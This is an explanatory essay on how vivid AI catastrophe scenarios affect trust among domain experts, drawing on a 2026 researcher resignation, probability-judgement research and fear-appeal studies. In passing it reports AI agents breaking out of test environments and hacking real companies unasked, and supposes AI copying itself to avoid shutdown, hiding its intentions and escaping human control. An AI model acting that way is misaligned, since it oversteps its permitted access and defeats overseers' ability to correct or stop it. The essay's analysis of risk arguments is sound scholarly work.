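# Vivid worst-case scenarios and the credibility of AI risk arguments with domain experts

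## What a worst-case scenario does in an argument about AI

A worst-case scenario is a concrete, step-by-step story of how a catastrophe could unfold. People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have told many such stories, including ones about an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war and a collapse of the power grid. The stories illustrate a more general case, the AI risk argument, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by one route or another. Some virologists, military analysts and grid engineers who read them may become more worried about AI, but others may notice a mistake, conclude that the author does not know the subject, and trust the general case less.

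In September 2026 the general case reached a very large audience with almost no story attached. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. He said their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, though he did not call it fake, and that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment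 science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

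ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Coxon conceded he needed to "work on" explaining how an AI catastrophe would happen, and wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". A warning about AI sounds empty without a scenario, but including one gives critics something to pick apart.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, soon criticized Coxon's post as vague and lacking proof or specific examples. Forlini mostly wanted evidence about the companies, such as emails, names, projects that someone could halt, and a proposed law. Coxon could have supplied all of that without explaining how an AI system would kill anybody. Other people ask for that explanation. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, recalled an AI investor complaining that "doomers"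 never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. The mathematicians Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, heard the question "But how?" so often in policy debates that they wrote a set of extinction stories to answer it.

Nuclear war is one of the most familiar worst-case scenarios, and experts can pick it apart. ABC News cites a report from the research organisation RAND, whose researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if AI became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access. A scenario that leaves out that condition will probably lose credibility with any reader who has worked on command and control. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at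 the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, went further and dismissed the doomsday arguments wholesale as "sci-fi". Coxon had made that dismissal easier by comparing the development of AI to *Terminator* in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026).

A better story does not always solve the problem. Nielsen points out that the strongest possible evidence of a route to extinction would be a detailed, checkable description of it, but that publishing the description would create the danger. He therefore thinks the vagueness that annoys the investor is worth preserving. He also notes that any route a human can describe in detail does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence, so the stories leave out what is supposed to make superintelligence dangerous. The worry about publishing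 instructions applies mainly to weapons. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, for example, machines gradually displace people from work, politics and farmland, and the story contains no instructions anyone could use to cause harm.

### The argument without the story

The argument for AI risk does not depend on any particular catastrophe. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, set out most of it in five short points the day Coxon's thread spread. Developers cannot program an AI system's behaviour the way they write ordinary software. Their methods can nudge a system towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. Systems do misbehave badly, and AIs from several developers recently hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to. The developers' plan, so far as they have one, is to make AI good enough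 at alignment training to align its successors better than people can align today's systems. They continue anyway, partly for money and partly because they think they are racing against others who would be less careful. Coxon stressed a further premise, that these systems will soon be superhuman and able to acquire real power and resources. Together, these points lead to the conclusion that people could lose control of something they cannot stop. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes a second broad path to catastrophe, in which an AI obeys a user who wants a weapon.

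Marks's five points don't explain how misbehaviour would lead to extinction, and scenarios are used to fill that gap. The break-outs happened, so nobody can call them implausible. Forlini thinks one of them, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI site Hugging Face, helps to explain why Coxon's post spread further than earlier warnings. But a break-in at a company is far from human extinction, and Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The extinction argument is about later systems, so it has to rely on scenarios rather than past incidents.

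### Four jobs for a scenario

What a mistake costs depends on what the story was for.

The least ambitious use of a worst-case scenario is to show that a danger is possible. For this an author needs one route on which every step could happen given what is known. This is a judgement of plausibility, not probability; Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate that was not derived from a scenario. Critch and Tsimerman mostly use scenarios this way. They sort extinction events by who, if anyone, intends the killing (nobody, a state, an institution, an individual, or the AI itself) and tell matching stories, which they offer as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Any event would fit one of these five categories, so the categories are not evidence of danger, and the argument depends on the stories. If a specialist shows that an indispensable step cannot happen, that story no longer shows that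 the danger is possible, and its author must repair or replace it. Getting an agency's name wrong would not affect the proof of possibility. Refuting one route does not show that there are no others, although an audience that has heard only that story may well think it does.

A scenario can also illustrate a danger that the author believes in on other grounds. Nielsen wants readers to take seriously that the laws of physics might allow a cheap, easy "recipe for ruin". He illustrates this with Ice-9 from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a form of ice that freezes any ordinary water it touches and so freezes the oceans. A chemist who proved that Ice-9 cannot exist would do little harm to Nielsen's case, because his point is that ending the world need not take much energy. Errors in an illustration barely weaken the argument's logic, but they make it less convincing to a reader who took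 the illustration for the evidence.

Forecasting is different because the details are the claim. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed attempt to predict the next few years of AI development, with a decision point near the end of 2027 after which humanity may or may not survive. Kokotajlo called it a best guess with a lot of uncertainty around it, and later said that 2028 was more likely. Each wrong step counts against both the forecast and the forecaster's record, though a missed date shows only that the forecaster got the timing wrong, not that the danger is absent. Nielsen also argues that a strong enough argument for extinction risk changes what people do and so tends to prevent what it describes. A forecast that failed because people heeded it can therefore look much like one that was wrong all along.

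Worst-case scenarios can also help people prepare. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025) describes strategic foresight, the practice of planning for several alternative futures, as a way to make more resilient choices now rather than to predict what will happen. It cites Jim Dator's "Four Futures", which are continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. A planner can use all four while knowing that at most one will come about. When a scenario is used this way, a mistake in it matters if it would change how people prepare. If a hospital rehearses for a regional blackout caused by a cyberattack and a storm causes the real one, the rehearsal is still useful. But if the hospital planned for two days without power and the outage lasts two weeks, it will have bought too little fuel.

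Writers and readers do not always agree on whether a story is a forecast or an illustration. Critch and Tsimerman say their stories are not inevitable, but the first has humanoid robots becoming commonplace from 2027 and unionised robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030, and readers tend to take dated events as predictions. A speaker may also take advantage of the confusion by letting a story pass for a forecast while it impresses people, then calling it an illustration once a specialist objects. Readers who have seen this done have some reason to distrust the label "illustrative".

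### The reader who can check the details

Credibility is how competent and how trustworthy an audience judges a source to be, and people questioned both in Coxon's case. On competence, Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer professed surprise at so definite a conclusion after "six weeks on the job". Coxon had actually spent four months at Anthropic, after a longer period at OpenAI. On trustworthiness, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he no longer gained from talking up the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Forlini counted the sacrifice in his favour. None of this bears on whether AI can kill everyone, but people who cannot judge a claim directly judge the person making it instead.

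Vividness is how concrete, detailed and easy to picture a message is. Critch and Tsimerman's image of solar panels spreading over farmland while people go hungry is much more vivid than the phrase "humans lose control." A fear appeal describes a threat in order to change what people think or do. Coxon's thread was one, since it raised the prospect of extinction and urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions. It gave everyone else little efficacy information, the part of a fear appeal that tells people what they can do and that it will work. When a friend of Forlini's who reports on the arts asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse, she found no answer in the thread.

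A domain expert is a specialist in the field where a scenario takes place, such as a virologist reading a story about an engineered pandemic, and may know little about AI. An AI expert, who researches or builds AI systems, usually lacks that specialist knowledge. Coxon, for example, knows pretraining but is presumably a layman on viruses.

This makes the domain expert an unusual reader. Most of the millions who saw Coxon's posts could not check the AI claims, and could not have checked the details of a catastrophe if the posts had included any. A virologist can check a pandemic scenario but often cannot check whether an AI system will be able to plan for months, hide its intentions or resist a shutdown. So the virologist judges the AI claims by the quality of the virology. This is reasonable, since carelessness about the subject a reader knows well is some evidence of carelessness elsewhere.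 But the evidence can be weak, because someone may be a poor virologist and an excellent judge of AI. The same inference can also mislead when an author who gets the virology right earns trust for AI claims that the virology doesn't support.

If the mistake is in a step that the catastrophe depends on, the virologist has refuted the story without having to infer anything about the author's general competence. In RAND's bioweapon scenario, as ABC News summarises it, humans rather than an autonomous AI are in charge of the attack. A biologist could assess nearly all of such a story on its merits, leaving an AI expert to judge only how much the AI helped.

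Several kinds of evidence bear on how domain experts respond to worst-case scenarios. Theory can explain why detail should help or hurt, but not by how much. Randomised experiments can show that fear, vividness or a factual error changes judgement, though mostly among members of the public and on subjects other than AI. Before-and-after studies measure how far AI risk arguments move their readers, but without a comparison group they cannot separate the argument's effect from the effect of answering the same question twice. Specialists who formally assess a scenario can identify the step they doubt. Published reactions give specialists' reasons in their own words, but only from those who cared enough to write. Scenario planners have long experience of getting sceptical experts to take a story seriously, but that experience is a record of what seemed to work, not a test of it.

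## Why detail can persuade and why it can discredit: the theory

Suppose a worst-case scenario about AI has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the steps before it have happened. The whole scenario happens only if every step does, so its chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even though no single step looks doubtful. A sixth step at 70% lowers the chance to about 12%, and with ten such steps it is below 3%.

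The multiplication reflects a simpler law, the conjunction rule, under which a story with several steps can never be more likely than any one of its steps. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* as perhaps the most basic law of probability. Every future in which an AI system escapes and a pandemic follows is also a future in which an AI system escapes, so the longer description cannot cover more cases than the shorter one. This holds whether or not the steps depend on each other.

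Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps gives the probability of that story, not of the catastrophe it describes. If the steps' probabilities are accurate and multiply to 17%, the probability of the catastrophe is at least 17%, and it may be much higher if the same catastrophe could happen in other ways. Critics sometimes mistake this lower bound for the probability of the catastrophe and conclude that the AI risk argument is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman accepted scenarios as a way to set bounds, stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main tool for judging how likely something is.

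### Why a longer story can feel likelier

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion plus the break.

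The two averages cannot both be right, but each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning the invasion may also have reminded the second group of a cause that the first group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low.

The added step raises the estimate because it supplies a cause. In another of the experiments, students read about a businessman under police investigation. They ranked it less likely that he had killed an employee than that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive has this effect when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely and does not come to mind unprompted. The claim that an AI system copies itself to other computers "so that nobody can switch it off" will probably seem more believable than the claim that it copies itself, although it might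 do so for other reasons.

Kahneman and Tversky's *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981) had earlier suggested that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine the situation leading to it. A "downhill" change makes a story more normal, while an "uphill" change introduces something unlikely. A good scenario runs mostly downhill from the present to its ending. It is most satisfying when people could not have seen the path themselves, and the intermediate steps then make the ending seem more likely.

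They also thought, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. A two-step story whose steps have chances of 90% and 40% has a 36% chance of happening, about twice that of the five-step story above. But its weakest link is weaker, so a reader who judges by weakest links will find the five-step story more plausible.

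Kahneman and Tversky added some hypotheses that nobody had yet tested. They expected people to favour stories that turn on dramatic events and to underrate slow, incremental change. If they were right, readers will find an engineered pandemic easier to believe than Critch and Tsimerman's story of machines gradually displacing people, whichever is more likely. They also expected people to favour an outcome with one plausible path over an outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Their example was a plan whose steps will each probably go well, though at least one will probably go wrong. The AI risk argument is largely a claim that an outcome could happen in many unlikely ways. A vivid scenario therefore makes one route seem likelier than it is without making the others more believable, and the others may account for most of the probability.

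Tversky later worked out a more general account with Derek Koehler. In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

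P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging. "Unpacking" a description into its parts usually raises its support. "Homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" tends to get more than plain "homicide", although the two cover the same deaths.

In an invented example, a reader's support is 1 for "AI causes a catastrophe" and 9 for "it doesn't", which gives a judged probability of catastrophe of 10%. If an author unpacks the catastrophe into a pandemic, a war, a grid collapse or some other disaster, and its support doubles to 2, the judged probability rises to about 18%. If a sceptic instead unpacks "it doesn't" into safeguards holding, progress stalling or governments stepping in, and its support doubles to 18, the probability falls to about 5%. Authors on either side can change readers' estimates considerably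 by unpacking only the outcome they argue for.

Koehler and colleagues note that unpacking may remind people of possibilities they had missed, in which case the higher figure is the better one. Adding an alternative route to an outcome can raise its probability, whereas adding a required step to a scenario can only lower it. Professionals are subject to these effects too. Koehler and colleagues cite research in which physicians and options traders assigned mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that totaled more than 100%, and *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* reports that lawyers assign higher probability to outcomes described in greater detail.

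More detail can also lower a probability estimate, even when none of the detail is wrong. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked students questions such as how likely it was that a happy eight-year-old hated some types of pets. Mentioning a typical example, tarantulas, hardly changed the answers, but mentioning an odd one, horses, lowered them. The average estimate across all items was 56.2 with no example and 44.6 with an untypical one. Hadjichristidis and colleagues concluded that people think of a category through its typical members, so an odd example lowers the estimate for the whole category. An author who writes "AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by..." and then gives an example a specialist finds far-fetched may persuade that specialist less than an author who gives no example.

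Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on the danger of AI, had warned about the opposite effect. In his blog post *Conjunction Fallacy*, he retold the Istanbul experiment and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

### The same detail, read by someone who can check it

Knowledge changes how a person reads, and the standard account of this in psychology is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and colleagues proposed in the 1980s. According to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, expert speakers and sound arguments had sometimes persuaded people better in earlier experiments and sometimes made no difference. Petty and Cacioppo explained these mixed results by proposing two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about a message, and the quality of its arguments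 determines whether it persuades them. On the peripheral route, they rely on surface cues, such as how expert the speaker seems. Lumen Learning's *Attitudes and Persuasion* lists having enough knowledge among the conditions for taking the central route.

A pandemic scenario might name a type of laboratory, an incubation period and the agency that responds. Most readers take these details as a surface cue that the author knows the subject. A virologist reads them as three claims, each of which is right or wrong, and may doubt a passage that other readers accept easily. So a story polished for the general public can fail with the people who are able to check it.

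The virologist is also likely to judge the claims about viruses by the central route and the claims about AI on the same page by the peripheral route, using the quality of the virology as her cue.

Persuasion researchers tend to contrast such cues with real argument. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, pointed out that considering the source can be rational, since people should treat medical advice from a doctor differently from advice on an anonymous blog. In their account, which uses Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), the quality of the evidence and the reliability of the source multiply each other. Increasingly strong evidence from a fully reliable source can bring a reader close to certainty, but with a partly reliable source the reader's belief levels out well before that. Adding detail to a scenario therefore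 does little to persuade a reader who only half trusts its author. The paper's two experiments, on students judging everyday arguments, supported this multiplicative relationship.

### What one mistake does to trust

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, built a simple model of a source, in their case a scientific instrument, that may or may not deserve trust. A working instrument always gives a true reading, while a faulty one gives random readings unrelated to the world. The user does not know which kind of instrument this is and has to learn about it and the world at the same time.

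Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out the same model for people. Call the reader's prior belief in a claim h, the probability that the source is reliable r, and the chance that an unreliable source would assert the claim anyway a. Once the source has asserted the claim, the reader should update as follows:

belief in the claim = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

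reliability of the source = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

In an example with illustrative numbers, a virologist thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. She then hears this claim from an author she thinks has a 60% chance of being reliable about AI. A reliable author asserts the claim if and only if it is true, and an unreliable one asserts it half the time, whether or not it is true. The chance that the claim is true and the author asserts it is 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.16. The chance that it is false and the author asserts it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.16. The two are equal, so her belief rises from 20% to 50%.

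Her estimate of the author's reliability changes too. It drops from 0.6 to 0.375 because she thought the claim unlikely, even though the author has made no mistake. In this model, trust falls whenever the prior belief is lower than a. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supports this account of how people revise their trust after an unlikely claim, and *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) studied the link between source and message in both directions. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe therefore starts at a disadvantage with a sceptical specialist, however good the scenario.

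The virologist reads the author's pandemic scenario and spots an error. Suppose reliable authors make errors like this 10% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time. Based on the error alone, her probability that the author is reliable falls from 0.6 to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.20), or 0.23. Replacing 0.6 with 0.23 in the first formula lowers her belief in the claim to 29%. (If she also counts the unlikely claim against the author, the probability that the author is reliable falls to 0.11.) Bovens and Hartmann discuss a similar procedure, in which a user calibrates a doubtful instrument against more reliable ones, much as the virologist checks the author against her own knowledge.

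The error lowered her belief only by reducing her trust in the author, and gave her no information about AI itself. In this model her belief cannot fall below the 20% she started with, because a source she doesn't trust at all leaves it unchanged. Merdes and colleagues compare this with a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows for sources who systematically say the opposite of the truth. In Olsson's model, a reader who thinks the author is such a source could end up below 20%. Suspecting the author of exaggeration isn't enough for that. An author who would warn about AI whatever the facts is an unreliable source with *a* equal to 1, and hearing the claim from someone she suspects of this would still raise the virologist's belief from 20% to about 38%.

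The result depends heavily on the 10%, the rate at which people who are reliable about AI make mistakes about viruses. A virologist has little idea what this rate is, and it may well be higher, since AI experts mostly have no training in virology. If it is 30%, the same error lowers the author's reliability only to 0.47 and belief in the claim only to 41%. If it is 50%, reliable and unreliable authors make the mistake equally often, so the error should not change her mind at all.

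| What the virologist finds in the scenario | Author's reliability, judged by that detail alone | Belief in the claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| She has not checked anything yet | 0.60 | 50% |
| An error that reliable authors make 10% of the time | 0.23 | 29% |
| An error that reliable authors make 30% of the time | 0.47 | 41% |
| A correct detail that reliable authors get right 90% of the time | 0.73 | 62% |

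A wrong detail hurts the author more (21 points) than a right one helps (12 points), because the virologist already somewhat expected the detail to be right. Even so, an author who gets such details right 90% of the time gains on average by including one the virologist can check, while an author who gets them right half the time loses on average.

A scenario usually has more than one such detail. If mistakes are independent, an author who gets 10% of details wrong has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten details. But if the virologist checks all ten and finds nine right and one wrong, that result is about 40 times more likely from a reliable author than from an unreliable one, so she should trust the author more than she did before. This works only if she counts the nine correct details. Mistakes are easier to notice than correct statements, so a reader may well count only the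 mistakes, though experiments would be needed to show whether specialists do this.

Merdes and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are idealisations, since real people do not make assertions at random. They defend the model as a minimal one for a reader who knows almost nothing about how the source arrived at the claim. It shows which quantities matter and the direction of each one's effect, but the 29% is only illustrative.

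### Trespassing in both directions

The difference between 29% and 41% depends on how well competence in one field predicts competence in another. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses this problem in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who judges questions in another without the competence to do so. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who made strong claims about vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne thinks that trespassers often fail to notice what they are missing because skill in their own field makes them confident in others, and he recommends more modesty.

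An AI expert who writes a pandemic scenario is trespassing, and so is a virologist who concludes from the scenario's bad virology that AI systems will be easy to control. Ballantyne also discusses questions that need evidence from several fields, and whether AI could help cause a pandemic is one of them. Trespassing is therefore hard to avoid, and readers should worry more about a failure to consult experts in the other field than about trespassing itself. If an AI expert gets an incubation period wrong, the error shows an ignorance of virology that everybody expected. It also suggests that the author didn't ask a virologist to check the draft. That lack of diligence matters more, because diligence seems more likely than factual knowledge to carry over from one field to another.

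### When a wrong detail weakens the argument

A reader who concludes from a wrong detail that the argument is weak is sometimes right. If the story is the argument, an error in a step it needs is an error in the argument. If the argument rests on the author's judgement, as when someone accepts Hubinger's 10% because Hubinger works on the problem, an error is evidence about that judgement, and the worked example applies. It applies much less to Marks's five points, because a virologist who doubted Marks could ask other AI experts about each point or read about the break-outs herself.

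The inference is weakest when the story is one of many routes to the same end. Suppose that powerful AI systems have escaped human control, and that ten independent routes could then each lead to catastrophe with a 5% chance. The chance of at least one happening is about 40%. If a specialist shows that one route is impossible, that chance falls only to about 37%.

Sceptics have two good answers to this arithmetic. First, the routes share a premise. If the chance that AI systems slip out of control is only 30%, the 40% becomes 12%, and no number of extra routes can take it above 30%, so a long list gives someone who doubts the premise no reason to be impressed. Second, authors presumably lead with their best story. If a virologist can refute that one, she may reasonably suspect that the other nine are worse.

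How far that second answer holds depends on how the author chose the story. Authors may pick a pandemic because everybody remembers one, or leave out the route they find most convincing because, as Nielsen fears, describing it would help someone follow it. A story chosen for such reasons is a poor sample of the rest. The virologist usually can't tell why the author chose it, though the author could say.

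### The winning move that nobody can name

Some people who worry about AI reject the demand for a specific scenario. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* uses chess to make the point. He could not predict Garry Kasparov's next move against a weaker player, but he could predict that Kasparov would win. If he could predict the moves too, he would play as well as Kasparov. By the same reasoning, people should expect to lose a contest with a much more capable AI system without being able to say how. On this view, a specialist who finds a flaw in one scenario has only ruled out a plan that such a system would avoid anyway.

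But this makes the claim very hard to check. Whatever safeguard a specialist describes, someone can answer that a cleverer opponent would find a way around it, and nothing the specialist knows can count against that answer. The prediction about Kasparov rests on a long record of games, but nobody has a comparable record of contests between AI systems and humanity.

The chess reply also assumes that a stronger player can win from the position in question. No one can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and a strong chess player who starts without a queen and both rooks will lose to plenty of ordinary club players. The reply therefore answers a specialist who says "you haven't shown me the move", but not one who says that no such move exists, because that is a claim about the position, which the specialist may know better than anyone. The RAND researchers made this second kind of claim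 about nuclear command and control, and their proviso about AI joining the decision chain concerned a different position.

Anyone who relies on the chess reply can still offer specialists a test by proposing tasks from their field, agreeing with them beforehand which results would show that an AI system is the stronger player, and letting them judge the results. There is already some evidence of this kind, because AI systems have hacked their way out of secure test environments in ways the builders presumably had not foreseen. But this evidence concerns computer security, and a virologist can reasonably ask for evidence from virology.

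## Experiments on frightening messages

Experts such as virologists can be frightened, and people who write worst-case scenarios often want to frighten them. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to learn whether they get people to quit smoking, drive safely or go for cancer screening. They still disagree about whether the messages work, and so do the institutions that might use them. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work.

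### Acting on the danger or on the fear

Early theorists treated fear as a drive. They expected frightened people to do whatever a message recommended because they wanted to get rid of the unpleasant feeling. *Cyber Security Fear Appeals* (Renaud and Dupuis, 2019) describes the psychologist Howard Leventhal's objection that some frightened people avoid the issue or deny the threat instead.

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built on Leventhal's work in her 1992 extended parallel process model. In this model, a reader first appraises the threat, judging how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). A reader who thinks the harm is trivial or remote loses interest and goes no further. A reader who takes it seriously becomes afraid, then judges whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

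If the action seems both effective and feasible, the reader turns to "danger control" and does something about the threat. If it doesn't, the reader turns to "fear control" and tries to manage the fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoidance, minimising the threat and rejecting the message among the ways people do this. A smoker who reads a leaflet about lung cancer may book a place at a stop-smoking clinic if the leaflet tells her about one that works. Otherwise she may decide that doctors exaggerate, which eases her fear without reducing her risk.

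That last reaction is the one that matters for credibility, because she has protected herself from the fear by lowering her opinion of the source. A specialist who dismisses a catastrophe scenario could be doing the same, or could have found a real mistake in it, and an onlooker would have trouble telling which.

### How much fear persuades

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening message, a neutral one or none, and then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightened group ended up 0.29 standard deviations further in the message's intended direction than the comparison group (d = 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This means the average person in the frightened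 group went further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was modest and varied a lot between experiments.

| Kind of message | Average effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Includes efficacy information | 0.43 | 92 |
| Includes no efficacy information | 0.21 | 154 |
| Stresses both severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 20 |
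| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | 17 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |

These figures come from comparing separate experiments that also differed in topic and audience, so they do not prove that adding efficacy information to a given message would double its effect. Fear appeals also worked slightly better in samples with more women.

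Tannenbaum and colleagues compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that had at least three levels of fear, and found almost no difference (d = −0.05). If that holds for AI, an author who replaces a story about human extinction with a smaller disaster that specialists find easier to accept may lose little persuasive force. But the confidence interval is wide (−0.34 to 0.24), and even a very frightening message about drugs or tooth decay is very different from one about extinction.

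Dolores Albarracín, a co-author, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. Her claim concerns averages over groups of experiments, and some individual experiments did find negative effects. Self and Rogers (1990) found that a frightening message with high efficacy moved people towards the recommendation (d = 0.64), while one with low efficacy moved them away from it (d = −0.55). Wong and Cappella (2009), with far larger samples, found effects of 0.81 with high efficacy and −0.01 with low. Both results fit Witte's model. Wurtele and Maddux (1987) found nearly the opposite, with an effect of 1.42 when the message contained no efficacy information and −0.11 when it told people that they were able to act. Each of their samples had only 40 people, so chance may explain much of this result.

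### Why the meta-analyses disagree

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled the experiments and found that strong fear appeals persuaded better than weak ones. Strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behaviour most, while strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses, such as avoidance.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, thought much of the confusion in the field came from flawed methods, and they set much stricter rules. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, testing all four combinations of high and low, and that measured what people did, not only what they thought or intended. Six studies qualified. In these, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71).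 Peters and colleagues advised using threatening messages only when a pilot study has shown that the intervention increases efficacy.

Both teams found that efficacy helps, but they disagree about whether a frightening message works without offering a remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a small positive effect (d = 0.21), and Peters and colleagues found none. Much of the gap probably comes from which outcomes each team counted. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, and attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. In their data, messages that stressed only severity shifted attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, although they report that their separate analyses of the three outcomes broadly agreed with the combined one. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review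 of newer research, covered 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that experiment, a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

The teams also defined a lack of efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues put a message in the "no efficacy" group if it did not mention a remedy. But a smoker who reads a frightening leaflet already knows that quitting helps, so she may feel capable of acting even if the leaflet never mentions it. In some of the experiments that vary efficacy deliberately, people in the low-efficacy group are told that the remedy is hard or unreliable.

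*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and found an average effect of 0.31, excluding effects on attitudes. Messages that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that didn't address whether it works. Telling people that they were able to carry out the action made no difference (0.29 with this information, 0.31 without). Messages that cast doubt on the remedy, such as by saying that people can catch HIV even while using a condom, still had a small positive effect of 0.23.

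Albarracín worked on both analyses, and more than half of the 2015 samples reappear in the later analysis, so it is not an independent check on the 2015 result. The finding on self-efficacy is less certain than the one on response efficacy. When Bigsby and Albarracín looked for experiments that varied the two separately, they found only Wurtele and Maddux's.

Peters and colleagues' six studies, though few, are the better guide to whether a warning gets people to act. Tannenbaum and colleagues' broader collection is more relevant to whether a warning changes what people think about a danger. This matters for a virologist who reads an AI scenario, because she will form an opinion long before she has any occasion to act on it.

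### Frightening messages about computer security

Most of this research concerns health, but computer security is closer to AI. In *The Cyber-Doom Effect*, Lawson, Yeo and colleagues (2016) studied the audience of *American Blackout*, a drama depicting a full worst-case scenario, which the National Geographic Channel broadcast in October 2013. In the story, a cyberattack cuts off power across the United States for ten days, and looting, riots and deaths follow. The president admits that the government cannot cope, and a family that has stockpiled food and weapons barely survives. The program opened with a warning from an academic at the National War College and told viewers that it drew on expert opinion. It suggested almost nothing that anyone could do.

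Lawson and colleagues collected 16,501 tweets with the programme's hashtag from the first night and about twelve hours afterwards. Two people coded a random tenth of them (1,649 tweets). About 36% expressed a sense of being at risk from such an attack, 26% said the threat was serious, 20% mentioned any response to it, and 1% expressed confidence in being able to cope. About one in six was fatalistic or said the writer would rather not think about the threat, and these reactions were more common in tweets that also expressed risk or severity. Lawson and colleagues concluded that extreme scenarios without a clear remedy are counterproductive.

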